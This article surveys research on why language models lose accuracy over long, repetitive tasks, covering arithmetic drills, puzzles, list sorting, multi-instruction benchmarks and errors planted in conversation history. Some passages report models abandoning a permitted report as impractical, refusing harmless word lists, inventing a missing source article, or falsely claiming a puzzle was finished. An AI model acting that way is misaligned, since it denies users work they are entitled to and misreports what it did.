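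The models stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a word or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running sum, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to having to keep track of the current total while doing something else. The result fits Zhang and colleagues' idea that solving and organising interfere with each other in a single stream, but doesn't test it, because the models here never have to decide what the next sub-task is.

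Models that write out their reasoning get very different results. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the model all the words at once and asked for one total. They searched for the largest number of words at which the model was still right at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

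If errors came at a constant rate, these figures would mean about one error in 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without writing out their working, none of the large models managed more than six words, including the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100.

A network could in principle learn to add a list in parallel, in one pass, so the poor results for direct answers may not last. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 2 × 2 matrices, which the model has to multiply in order. Models that answered directly couldn't multiply even two matrices, while models that wrote out their reasoning did far better, as they had with addition.

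*Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, none of them recent, on adding up products of single digits step by step, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4. Every model was perfect with up to 12 products, and its accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30, whether it had 8 billion parameters or 235 billion. The paper calls this a hard limit of the architecture, which is hard to accept because GPT-5, also a language model that writes one token at a time, added 2,176 looked-up numbers in one turn. A shared cap on the length of the answers would also make models of very different size fail at the same point.

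### Long multiplication by number of digits

Multiplication is the repetitive task that has been tested the longest. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove that if each row of a long multiplication has some fixed chance of being wrong, the chance of a correct product goes to zero as the numbers get longer, even if the model adds the rows perfectly. They attribute a wrong row to the model either picking the wrong numbers to multiply (the wrong sub-task in the 4738 × 6295 example) or multiplying the right ones incorrectly (the badly solved sub-task).

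In their measurements, which Patil and colleagues quote, GPT-4 got 59% of products right for three-digit numbers and 4% for four-digit ones. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If a constant error rate per digit product explained the 59%, accuracy on four-digit numbers would be 39%. The comparison is crude because the number of additions and carries also grows, but it again suggests that accuracy falls faster than simple compounding would predict.

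In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled beyond nine digits, while GPT-4o struggled with four.

Results from 2026 depend almost entirely on which model is tested and whether it can write out its working. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 products, including every product of two one-digit numbers, and limited them to ten tokens, which leaves no room for working. The best model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got only 60.8% right. By contrast, three large models got every product right in *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test that its maker reran in June 2026.

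| Digits | GPT-4 (2023) | Gemma 4 E2B, direct answer (October 2026) | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | – | 40% | 5 of 5 each |
| 3 × 3 | 59% | 2.6% | 5 of 5 each |
| 4 × 4 | 4% | – | 5 of 5 each |
| 6 × 6 | – | – | 5 of 5 each |
| 7 × 7 | – | – | 5 of 5 each |
| 9 × 9 | – | – | 5 of 5 each |

The last column may be misleading. The test has only one pair of numbers per size, and most of the pairs are patterns such as 1,234 × 5,678. The nine-digit pair, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, has a well-known product, so a model could answer correctly from memory. The comparison with 2025 is also uncertain. No model got the nine-digit product right in May 2025, but JavaScript had rounded the number in the answer key, so the test may have marked a correct answer wrong. Still, all three models also got the smaller products right every time, and memory probably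 doesn't explain all of that. Some other 2026 models did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32 of 35 right, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

In Bolton and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, about as much as the total for 4738 × 6295 is when a product is skipped or altered. So we can't tell from a wrong total of plausible size whether the model dropped a sub-task or never split the problem at all.

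Anand's *Are LLMs any good at mental math* quotes a response from the 2025 run that contains several kinds of intermediate error. The model had to multiply 1,234,567 by 8,901,234. It correctly rewrote the second number as 9,000,000 − 98,766, but then rewrote 98,766 as 100,000 − 12,234 instead of 100,000 − 1,234. This gave it a wrong sub-task, and the extra digit affected every later step. The model also got the product with 12,234 slightly wrong and made a mistake in the last subtraction that left the result about ten times too small. It then detected a problem, skipped the working and wrote down 10,989,343,694,778. This guess was closer than the calculated result, matching the first five digits of the right answer, 10,989,169,755,678.

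Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested whether models were misreading the numbers by giving them the same problems as text, images and audio. The models could read the numbers more than 99% of the time in every format but still made multiplication errors. Accuracy fell as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits increased. This product is 16 for 47 × 36 and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Above 100, accuracy was often close to zero.

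*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores for larger models from this year, pooled over many small numerical tasks, including multiplication. When the numbers got longer than the benchmark's normal range, GPT-5.4 fell from 76.6% to 40.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 82.2% to 50.0%. Gemini 3 fell from 92.5% to 63.4% with minimal reasoning, but only from 86.4% to 85.0% with extended reasoning, which used 21 times as many tokens. The paper is rough (its reference list still has a reminder to check one of the entries), so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers. The pattern matches Sinha and colleagues' finding that written reasoning matters most when the task is long.

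### The dispute over puzzles

The best-known argument about long, simple tasks began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers that tested reasoning models on puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work while the rules stay the same. Reasoning models did well with few disks, but their performance collapsed at seven or eight. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The title means that the models only seem to reason.

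One reply was that the models had run out of space, since writing out the 32,767 moves for 15 disks takes more text than many models could produce in 2025. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes models that write shorter, incomplete answers on large puzzles, apparently because a full solution would not fit. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the collapse comes much earlier, on puzzles whose solutions fit easily. Seven or eight disks need only 127 or 255 moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move came after about 40 moves, and with ten disks, which need 1,023, it came within about the first 100. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the experiment.

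I think they win this point for the middling sizes, where the collapse starts. The reply may be right about the largest ones.

The other reply was that the models knew how to solve the puzzle and failed only at carrying out the solution. In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, Opus and Lawsen (2025) asked several of the same models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, though the test was preliminary and the paper doesn't give full figures. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that the models in Apple's study must have known the right plan, because they followed it for dozens of moves before their first mistake.

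The program is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many programming textbooks and a model can reproduce it without being able to follow it for 200 moves. Opus and Lawsen say much the same. Both sides agree that the models can state the method but can't reliably apply it move by move, and they disagree about whether to call this a failure of reasoning.

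The failure is easier to see in a small model. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B had to move seven disks. It made no mistakes in the first 22 moves, but at move 23 it put disk 5 on a peg that already held disk 3, which the rules forbid. It then wrote 40 more moves, many of them impossible, and at move 63 falsely claimed that all the disks had arrived. The shortest solution takes 127 moves.

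Newer experiments complicate the distinction between knowing a procedure and carrying it out. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy in the prompt and asked for one move per call, along with the resulting position. This removes both the need to plan and the problem of length. In this setup, o4-mini's error rate on the Tower of Hanoi was at most 8% at any step, for up to 12 disks.

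The result was different for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle from Apple's study in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places on a row of squares by sliding and jumping. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 15 pieces a side need 255 moves, as many as eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. The models got most moves right almost every time, but they failed more than half the time on a few moves, o4-mini from 12 pieces a side and GPT-5.2 at 15, both at low reasoning effort. Different models failed at different moves. Each call starts afresh, so these errors don't come from losing track in a long output. They aren't random either, because a model fails repeatedly at the same position. Applying a known rule to an awkward position apparently takes some reasoning.

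This is also a problem for the compounding law. If a model has a 60% error rate on one move and almost none on the other 254, its average accuracy per move is above 99.7%. From that average, the law predicts a roughly even chance of solving the whole puzzle, but the actual chance is at most 40%.

### From drills to real work

Researchers can lengthen a synthetic task without making its steps harder, and can generate problems that no model has seen. In the key-lookup task, only the amount of text changed from turn to turn, so it is fairly certain that models get worse with length alone. This would be difficult to show with reports or legal contracts, because longer ones also tend to be more complicated.

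Some of these tasks allow shortcuts, so the score doesn't measure how reliably a model repeats an operation. Patil and colleagues asked for sums of one number repeated up to 300 times, and Claude 3.5 Haiku never failed because it multiplied instead of adding. Their scoring also accepts any answer within 0.5% of the correct one. In the 4738 × 6295 example, this would pass a model that gave 47 × 95 as 4,365 but fail one that skipped that product. Hou and colleagues accept only fully correct answers, but their scoring doesn't distinguish between kinds of error.

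Sinha and colleagues say that progress on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. In real work, steps differ in difficulty, several plans may be right, and a worker can repair a mistake, which their main score doesn't credit. "Necessary" may be too strong, at least for arithmetic, because a model that can run code doesn't need to add 100-digit numbers itself.

Some evidence suggests that scores on drills don't carry over to other tasks. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning had the highest score on short number drills, 92.5%, but solved only 26.4% of a set of school word problems. GPT-5.4 had the lowest drill score but solved 96.8% of the word problems. The 26.4% is low for such a strong model and may be partly due to how the answers were formatted, but even a much smaller gap would be a reason not to rank models for a job by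 their drill scores.

A model that checks a report sentence by sentence can't use a calculator, so it has to do every step itself. The steps also vary more than letters in a string, because some sentences can be checked against one line of the source and others need three paragraphs. This makes the uneven errors in Checkers Jumping a better guide to the task than the smooth curves for letter replacement.

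## Experiments that count dropped items and wrong sub-tasks

A few experiments distinguish skipped items from wrongly handled ones, which most of the drills above don't do. They use tasks in which a program can compare the items in the prompt with those in the answer, such as sorting a list of names or writing a report that must contain certain words.

### Sorting the presidents

In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shuffled lists of US presidents and asked it to put them in the order they served. They left out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whose terms weren't consecutive, which left a pool of 43 names. They first asked the model when each presidency began and kept only the names it dated correctly, so not knowing a date can't explain a missing name. They ran 20 trials at each of ten list lengths.

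| Names in the prompt | Trials with a missing name | Trials with an added name | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| 15 | 15% | 5% | 0.96 |
| 20 | 20% | 0% | 0.97 |
| 25 | 55% | 10% | 0.97 |
| 30 | 55% | 20% | 0.96 |
| 35 | 45% | 55% | 0.99 |
| 40 | 15% | 85% | 0.99 |
| 43 | 5% | 95% | 1.00 |

The last column is Spearman's ρ, which equals 1 when two lists have the same order. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman computed it after removing the missing and added names, so it stays near 1 even where more than half of the answers lack a name. The counts are also inconsistent, because another table in the paper shows added names in lists of 2 and 10, where this one shows none.

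The added names were always real presidents. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman suggest that the model falls back on the full list it learned in training and ignores the instruction to use only the names given. The averages partly fit this explanation. If GPT-4.1 had listed every president in response to a 40-name prompt, it would have added five names, the three absent from the pool plus Cleveland and Trump. It added 3.25 on average. Listing every president in response to a 25-name prompt would have added 20 names, but the average was 0.25. So the model mostly uses the names in the prompt when these cover about half of the presidents, and tends to return to the memorised list when they cover nearly all of them.

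The 43 names in the prompt included everyone except Cleveland and Trump, so those two were presumably the additions. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to lists the model hasn't memorised, such as the sentences of a new report.

Reciting a memorised list doesn't explain the omissions, because a full recital would include everyone. The paper points out that James K. Polk, whom the model dropped most often (11 times), is fairly obscure. But the model also dropped Andrew Jackson, who isn't obscure, 10 times and Andrew Johnson 9 times. This may be partly because their names are similar.

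Both errors disappeared when GPT-5 reasoned at medium or high effort, with every list in exactly the right order. At minimal effort, it ordered the list perfectly in only 5% of trials with 40 names. The evidence on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is unclear, because the text reports perfect ordering with extended thinking but an appendix table gives 55% at 43 names. In a sample of its reasoning, Claude makes a kind of checklist, which a model that answers directly doesn't have. It writes out the presidents with their dates, marks some as "not on the list", and then copies out the answer.

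The same paper contains a clear case of an altered sub-task. Models received the names of all 43 presidents and had to pick out those whose first names begin with A, B or C before sorting them. GPT-4.1 picked the right set in 2 of 100 trials. It often applied the test to surnames instead, so it included Biden and both Bushes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the right set 81 times without extended thinking and 99 times with it, and GPT-5 at medium effort did so every time.

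When the condition was birth in Ohio or Virginia, GPT-4.1 picked the wrong set in all 100 trials, each time including James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore, who were born in neither state. The error is systematic, like the repeated failures in Checkers Jumping.

### How one skip moves every later answer

A single dropped item can cause several errors if the answers are read by position. In the letter-replacement task, the correct output for ADBAA is BACBB. A model that skips the D and does everything else correctly writes BCBB. When the two outputs are compared position by position, the second and third letters are wrong, the fourth matches by chance, and the fifth is missing, so one skipped letter counts as three errors.

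The effect grows with the length of the list. Suppose a model answers 20 questions, skips one at random and gets the other 19 right. If every answer after the gap is one place too early and is marked wrong, the average score is 47.5%, although the model answered 95% of the questions correctly. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another, counts only one error in the same output.

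A shift is harder to spot with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose only the seventh of ten sentences is false, and the model skips the third and writes nine unnumbered verdicts. All of them will be "true" except the sixth, so a reader who trusts the order will delete the sixth sentence, which is true, and keep the seventh, which is false. If the model writes the sentence number beside each verdict, the skip leaves a visible gap at number three and the other verdicts stay attached to the right sentences.

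A shift may also explain why GPT-4.1 ordered recent presidents less accurately than early ones in the presidents study. Its accuracy was 94.5% for presidents of the 18th century, 51.0% for the 19th, 29.3% for the 20th and 31.9% for the 21st. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman attribute the pattern partly to how well known the names are, but recent presidents are among the best known. The four presidents the model dropped most often took office between 1829 and 1865, and each drop moves every later president up one place. If the score compares exact places, as it seems to, well-known presidents would be marked wrong because of names dropped earlier in the list.

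The paper's procedure for finding added names has a similar weakness. It counts a name as added if its position in the answer is past the length of the prompt's list, so it would also count a genuine name that an earlier insertion had pushed past that point. Barack Obama and Joe Biden, the last two names in the sequence, top the paper's list of added names with 18 and 17 appearances, and some of these may be genuine names in the wrong place. The number of affected trials is more reliable, because the procedure counts a name as added only when the answer is too long.

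Counting the answers catches a single skipped item but misses a skip combined with an addition. If a model drops the fifth name and inserts a new one in twelfth place, its list has the right length, but every place from the fifth to the twelfth is wrong.

### Hundreds of keywords in one report

Instruction-following tests measure omission at much greater lengths. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) built IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words, each in its exact form. They tested 20 models, with five runs at each count. When given 500 words, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9% of them and GPT-4o included 15.4%. The strongest reasoning models stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then fell, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and the weakest models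 fell early and levelled off between 7% and 15%.

The benchmark separates omissions, where a word doesn't appear at all, from modifications, where a variant appears instead, such as "strategic" for "strategy". Modifications make up the largest share of errors when the list is short. With 50 words, GPT-4o missed 17% of them, and the published ratio of the two errors implies that it omitted about 6% of the words and modified 11%. With 500 words, it missed 85%, omitting about 79% and modifying 6%. Llama 4 Scout had the highest ratio of omissions to modifications at 500 words, 35 to 1.

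These ratios probably exaggerate omission a little. The program records a modification only if the text matches at least the first 80% of the word's letters. "Accountable" shares only the first nine of the 14 letters in "accountability", so it would count as an omission, although the paper uses this pair to illustrate modification. A missing keyword also isn't always strictly a dropped input, because the model may have processed the word and found no place for it. OpenAI's o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens when it had 500 words to include, so every third word would have had to be a keyword.

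Newer models far exceed these limits. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), by Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents, repeated the experiment in May 2026. Three of the original models scored within about ten percentage points of their old curves. The newer models included all 500 words, so the company enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% at 5,000, with one dip at 4,000.

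At the highest counts, the models failed by abandoning the task instead of losing track of single items. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the full report was impractical. Claude Opus 4.7 returned refusals, apparently because combinations of harmless words set off a safety filter, and the company had to remove suspicious words from the vocabulary.

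This is a vendor's blog post, and its sample is small. The whole project made 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, including trial runs. Arize also cautions that a model's success at including named words doesn't prove it will follow other kinds of instruction. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still omits about 50.

### Fewer rules, all of them required

Tests that require a model to satisfy every rule at once give much lower limits. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) combined up to 12 rules of 36 kinds, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs or making each sentence longer than the last. A program checked every rule, and a compatibility test removed impossible combinations. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, satisfied all the rules less than half the time once there were seven rules. Twelve of the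 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

GPT-5.5 can include 99% of 5,000 keywords and still fail a test with seven rules, partly because the two tests score differently and partly because keywords are an easy kind of rule. A model satisfies a keyword rule as soon as it writes the word, but it can break a rule about the number of sentences in the last line. In Vasileva's data, the rule to include given words had a pass rate of about 80%, compared with 43% for all rules together, and adding other rules hardly affected it. Relative to the initial pass rate, each added rule lowered the pass rate twice as much for rules about structure as for rules about words.

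Averaged over all models, the pass rate for a single rule among k rules is close to 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1). With eight rules, the measured rate is 40.7%, and all eight hold in 5.7% of answers. That is far more than the product of the single-rule rates, since 0.407^8 is less than 0.1%. Vasileva finds that failures are nearly independent and concludes that this product is roughly the chance of satisfying every rule, but the pooled figures don't fit that conclusion. As with the mix of easy and hard inputs, strong models and easy rules raise the share of perfect answers above what the average predicts. Failures also have common causes, since a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count.

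Some of the low scores may reflect malformed output. The prompt required models to put the answer between markers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so only 73% of the time. Its overall score was 22.4% for both single rules and whole answers, which suggests that many of its answers failed completely rather than missing a few rules.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested models with up to 160 rules. The models had to write a short essay while following five structural rules, such as ending with a specified sentence, and a growing number of rules to include or avoid particular words.

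| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

The figures are the share of answers that followed every rule. If Claude Sonnet 5's error rate per rule had stayed the same as with 10 rules, it would have written a perfect essay 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The actual decline is much steeper, as in the letter and Pauli drills. Harder rules can't explain it, because the five structural rules make up half of a 10-rule prompt and only 6% of an 80-rule one. But a short essay may not have room for dozens of required words.

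A few answers in this experiment literally repeated sub-tasks. A Qwen model sometimes got stuck repeating a short clause and never reached the closing sentence. Other times it wrote a complete essay and then repeated it word for word. Eliav rescored 43 Qwen answers in which duplicates or leaked planning text hid an essay that followed the rules.

The measured failure rate depends on how a study counts failures as well as on the number of instructions. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) added up to ten instructions to the same writing tasks and checked the answers with both a rule-checking program and GPT-4o. With five instructions, the program found that 57.4% of answers followed all of them, while GPT-4o accepted 81.5%. With more instructions, the gap widened, with the program accepting 21.3% and GPT-4o 65.7%. A study that uses a model to look for dropped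 instructions may therefore miss many of them.

### Early items and late items

Jaroslawicz and colleagues also used IFScale to measure whether a word's place in the list affects its chance of appearing in the output. They divided the error rate for the last third of the list by the error rate for the first third, so a ratio above 1 means models miss later words more often. For most models, the ratio was low for short lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 words and then fell to between 1.0 and 1.5. GPT-4.1 mini had a ratio of 3.37 at 100 words and 1.62 at 500.

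They read the decline as a change from favouring early words to failing everywhere. Part of the decline follows from the high error rates alone. Llama 4 Scout missed 93% of the words at 500, so even if it had missed every word in the last two thirds, it would have missed about 80% of the first third, and the ratio couldn't have exceeded about 1.25. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed only 31%, had a ratio of 1.67 at 250 words and 1.78 at 500, so its bias towards early words didn't fade. Ratios for short lists are also unreliable, because strong models make so few errors there.

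Position has little effect in shorter lists. In lists of ten instructions, *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between an instruction's position and whether models followed it. Vasileva shuffled the rules in every prompt and found an average correlation with position of only 0.029. These results are compatible with IFScale, where the bias becomes pronounced only when models have far more instructions to follow.

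Where in the answer an instruction applies may matter more than where it appears in the prompt. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested three models on over 8,000 prompts that combined a formatting rule with another task. The models followed the formatting rule 2% to 21% less often than they did without the other task. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer, which a model has to satisfy after writing everything else. Stating the rule more prominently and repeating it at the end of the prompt brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%, though the reminder became unreliable when the prompt contained several rules.

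### Wrong order and wrong sub-tasks

When there is no memorised sequence to complete, models seem to invent steps much less often than they leave them out. In *seqBench*'s puzzles, where a model must navigate rooms and collect keys, Llama 4 Maverick rarely invented rooms or facts, even on long paths. Models' first mistakes also tended to come earlier in longer puzzles, whereas with a constant error rate per step, the total length would not affect the early steps.

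A model can also attempt every step but in the wrong order. Reicin (2026) tested this with rephrased *Jeopardy!* questions in *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, an honours thesis at Emory University. One prompt had the model answer the questions in sequence, and the other made it jump between them. Across 10,000 evaluations of six open models, accuracy fell by up to 72% when the prompt required jumps. Between 33% and 60% of the failures were violations of the order rather than gaps in knowledge.

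Reicin then tried prompts that told the model to plan first or that spelled out the path, with up to 300 questions. The best prompt raised coverage, the share of steps the model attempted, from about 21% to about 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to about 22%. So a prompt can prevent most omissions even though most answers are still wrong. A path the model wrote itself worked about 17% better than the same kind of path supplied by a program.

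Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, tried to measure separately how often models choose the wrong sub-task and how often they solve the right one badly. They describe reasoning as a series of updates to the model's current guess:

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

Here eₖ is the distance between the guess after step k and the right answer. The weight γₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new result moves the guess. The alignment αₖ, between −1 and 1, measures how well the sub-question bears on the answer, and εₖ is the noise in solving it. With γ = 0.5 and no noise, a well-chosen sub-question (α = 1) halves the error, an irrelevant one (α = 0) leaves it unchanged, and a misleading one (α = −0.5) increases it by a quarter. So solving a badly chosen sub-question perfectly still doesn't reduce the error. The equation is an assumption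 about how reasoning works, and it has no term for a sub-question that the model never asks.

One study gave models transcripts of card, dice and chess games with hidden rules and asked for the rules. Two annotators sorted the failures of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok 3 Mini. Errors in breaking down the task accounted for 3.4% to 14.0% of failures, depending on the model and game, and errors in solving it accounted for 79% to 95%. The most common solving error was doing arithmetic on things like card suits.

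The split between breakdown and solving errors depends on how invented rules are classified. Jin and colleagues count them as solving errors, but a model that applies a rule nobody set is arguably working on an invented sub-task. Counting them as breakdown errors raises DeepSeek-R1's share of breakdown errors in chess from 5.8% to 23%. The games also require a model to discover rules, so they are weak evidence about repetitive tasks, where the rule is known from the start.

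Models also invent sub-tasks when an input is missing. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) removed one article from prompts that asked for a comparison of three. Models often made up the missing article, sometimes labelling it hypothetical, when they should have pointed out that it was missing. Another test asked models to judge how well a response answered a question based on an article, but left out the question, the article or the response. Models often judged how well the response summarised the article instead. GPT-4o's answers were fully satisfactory in only 6% to 12% of these cases, depending on the task.

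Some answers even include a note that they may not meet a condition in the question. When GPT-4o had to name Spanish explorers who had sailed around the world, it listed Ferdinand Magellan and added that he was born in Portugal. Hao and colleagues found such answers repeatedly, usually with a famous name, and suggest that the notes result from training models to explain themselves. They read the answers by hand but did not count how often this happens, and they tested no reasoning models.

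## Experiments that plant errors in the model's earlier output

An early mistake can cause later ones through dependence or conditioning. In dependence, a later step uses the wrong result. For example, a wrong carry makes the next digit of a sum wrong even if the model adds perfectly. In conditioning, also called self-conditioning, the model does worse on later steps because its context contains mistakes, even if those steps don't use them. Parallel sub-tasks, such as checking ten separate sentences, don't use each other's results, so an early mistake could affect the others only through conditioning.

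### Scoring each step from the model's own total

Sinha and colleagues score each step in their running-sum task from the model's own previous total. Suppose the correct totals are 45, 33 and 63, and a model writes 45, 35 and 65. Its last total is wrong, but its last step is right, because the last word is worth 30 and 35 + 30 is 65. Under this score, dependence alone makes every total after an error wrong but leaves step accuracy flat. If step accuracy falls during a run, the cause must be something else, such as conditioning or the growing length of the context.

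The score also counts corrections as errors. If a model wrote 35 by mistake and then gave 63, its total would be right, but that second step would be marked wrong because the model added 28 instead of 30.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows a model relying on its own earlier answers. Qwen3-8B, answering without written reasoning, received one ledger record per message. It had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code and add two numbers. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited one of the model's answers, about 100 steps into each run, so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, and 16 to 20 steps later the count was still exactly 10 too high. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it, usually at the next step.

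Another of Serval's experiments comes close to testing conditioning on parallel work. A block of irrelevant text before each message made the count wrong on 5,072 of 8,000 lines. The model doesn't need the count to add the two numbers in a record, so if the wrong counts had made it less accurate in general, it should have made more mistakes in these sums and codes. Its error rate on them was 0.58%, compared with 0.77% without the irrelevant text. On a second machine, the data were also compatible with an increase of up to 62%, so a modest effect is possible. Wrong counts that rise by one each time may also be harder for a model to recognize as mistakes than scattered errors.

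### Histories with a chosen error rate

The conversation's length and the number of earlier errors both grow during a run, so either could cause a fall in step accuracy. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was equally long in every version, so a difference in accuracy between versions comes from the errors.

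With an error-free history, the smaller Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. The decline was smaller in larger models, and Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in these three models.

Sinha and colleagues ran 100 samples for each Qwen3 and Gemma 3 model but only 20 to 50 for the largest ones. With 50 samples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences in accuracy between neighbouring error rates could easily be due to chance. The evidence for conditioning is that accuracy declines across models and across the whole range of error rates.

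They suggest that conditioning has the same source as in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model is trained to produce the likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which would explain why size doesn't help.

Serval has a little evidence for the effect of length. Its ledger task also required the model to recognise records it had already seen. Among steps with no earlier error of any kind, the model made 3 recognition errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it. Five errors are very few, and the model also missed repeats of records seen 150 or 300 steps earlier more often than repeats of recent ones. Those long-gap repeats could only occur late in the run.

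Before these experiments, *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) found that a model with two billion parameters was 7 to 200 times as likely to make a given type of error when the code in its prompt already contained an error of that type. The researchers didn't plant those errors, so some of the increase may come from files in which that error is easy to make. Most of the model's errors appeared after code without the same type of error.

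### Reasoning, shorter histories and self-checks

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or that the models may start each turn afresh because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers read some of the reasoning and found no references to earlier answers. If the models added up all the words again in every turn, they would have avoided depending on earlier totals as well as self-conditioning. This doesn't fit well with the relative score, though, which would mark a recomputed total as a wrong step whenever the planted total before it was wrong.

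Chain-of-thought prompting alone didn't stop Gemma 3 models from self-conditioning when a program supplied their earlier working, errors included. This test is hard to do well because changing only the final answer of an earlier turn leaves correct working that contradicts it. The test then measures how the model handles a contradiction.

Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total at each turn and recalculate it from the whole history if necessary. The Gemma 3 models became more accurate in early turns, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself.

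Removing history worked better. When Gemma 3 12B was given only its most recent turns, its performance improved as the number of turns decreased. This suits the running sum because each new total depends only on the last total and the new word. A model that has to recognise a record from 300 turns earlier needs the history.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, compared full histories with a correct summary in 100-turn dialogues where models had to track quantities such as budgets and stock. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions didn't get harder. The answers stayed fairly consistent and coherent as they became wrong, so a user might not notice. When a program replaced the history with the exact current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The summary removes wrong values,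 the sight of earlier errors and most of the text at once, so this result doesn't show which of the three lowered accuracy. The models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) are also old.

In a separate test, Şenol split 48 maths problems into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of them when it saw only the user's messages and 69% when it also saw its own earlier replies. In everyday conversations, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often gave answers of the same quality with about an eighth of the context.

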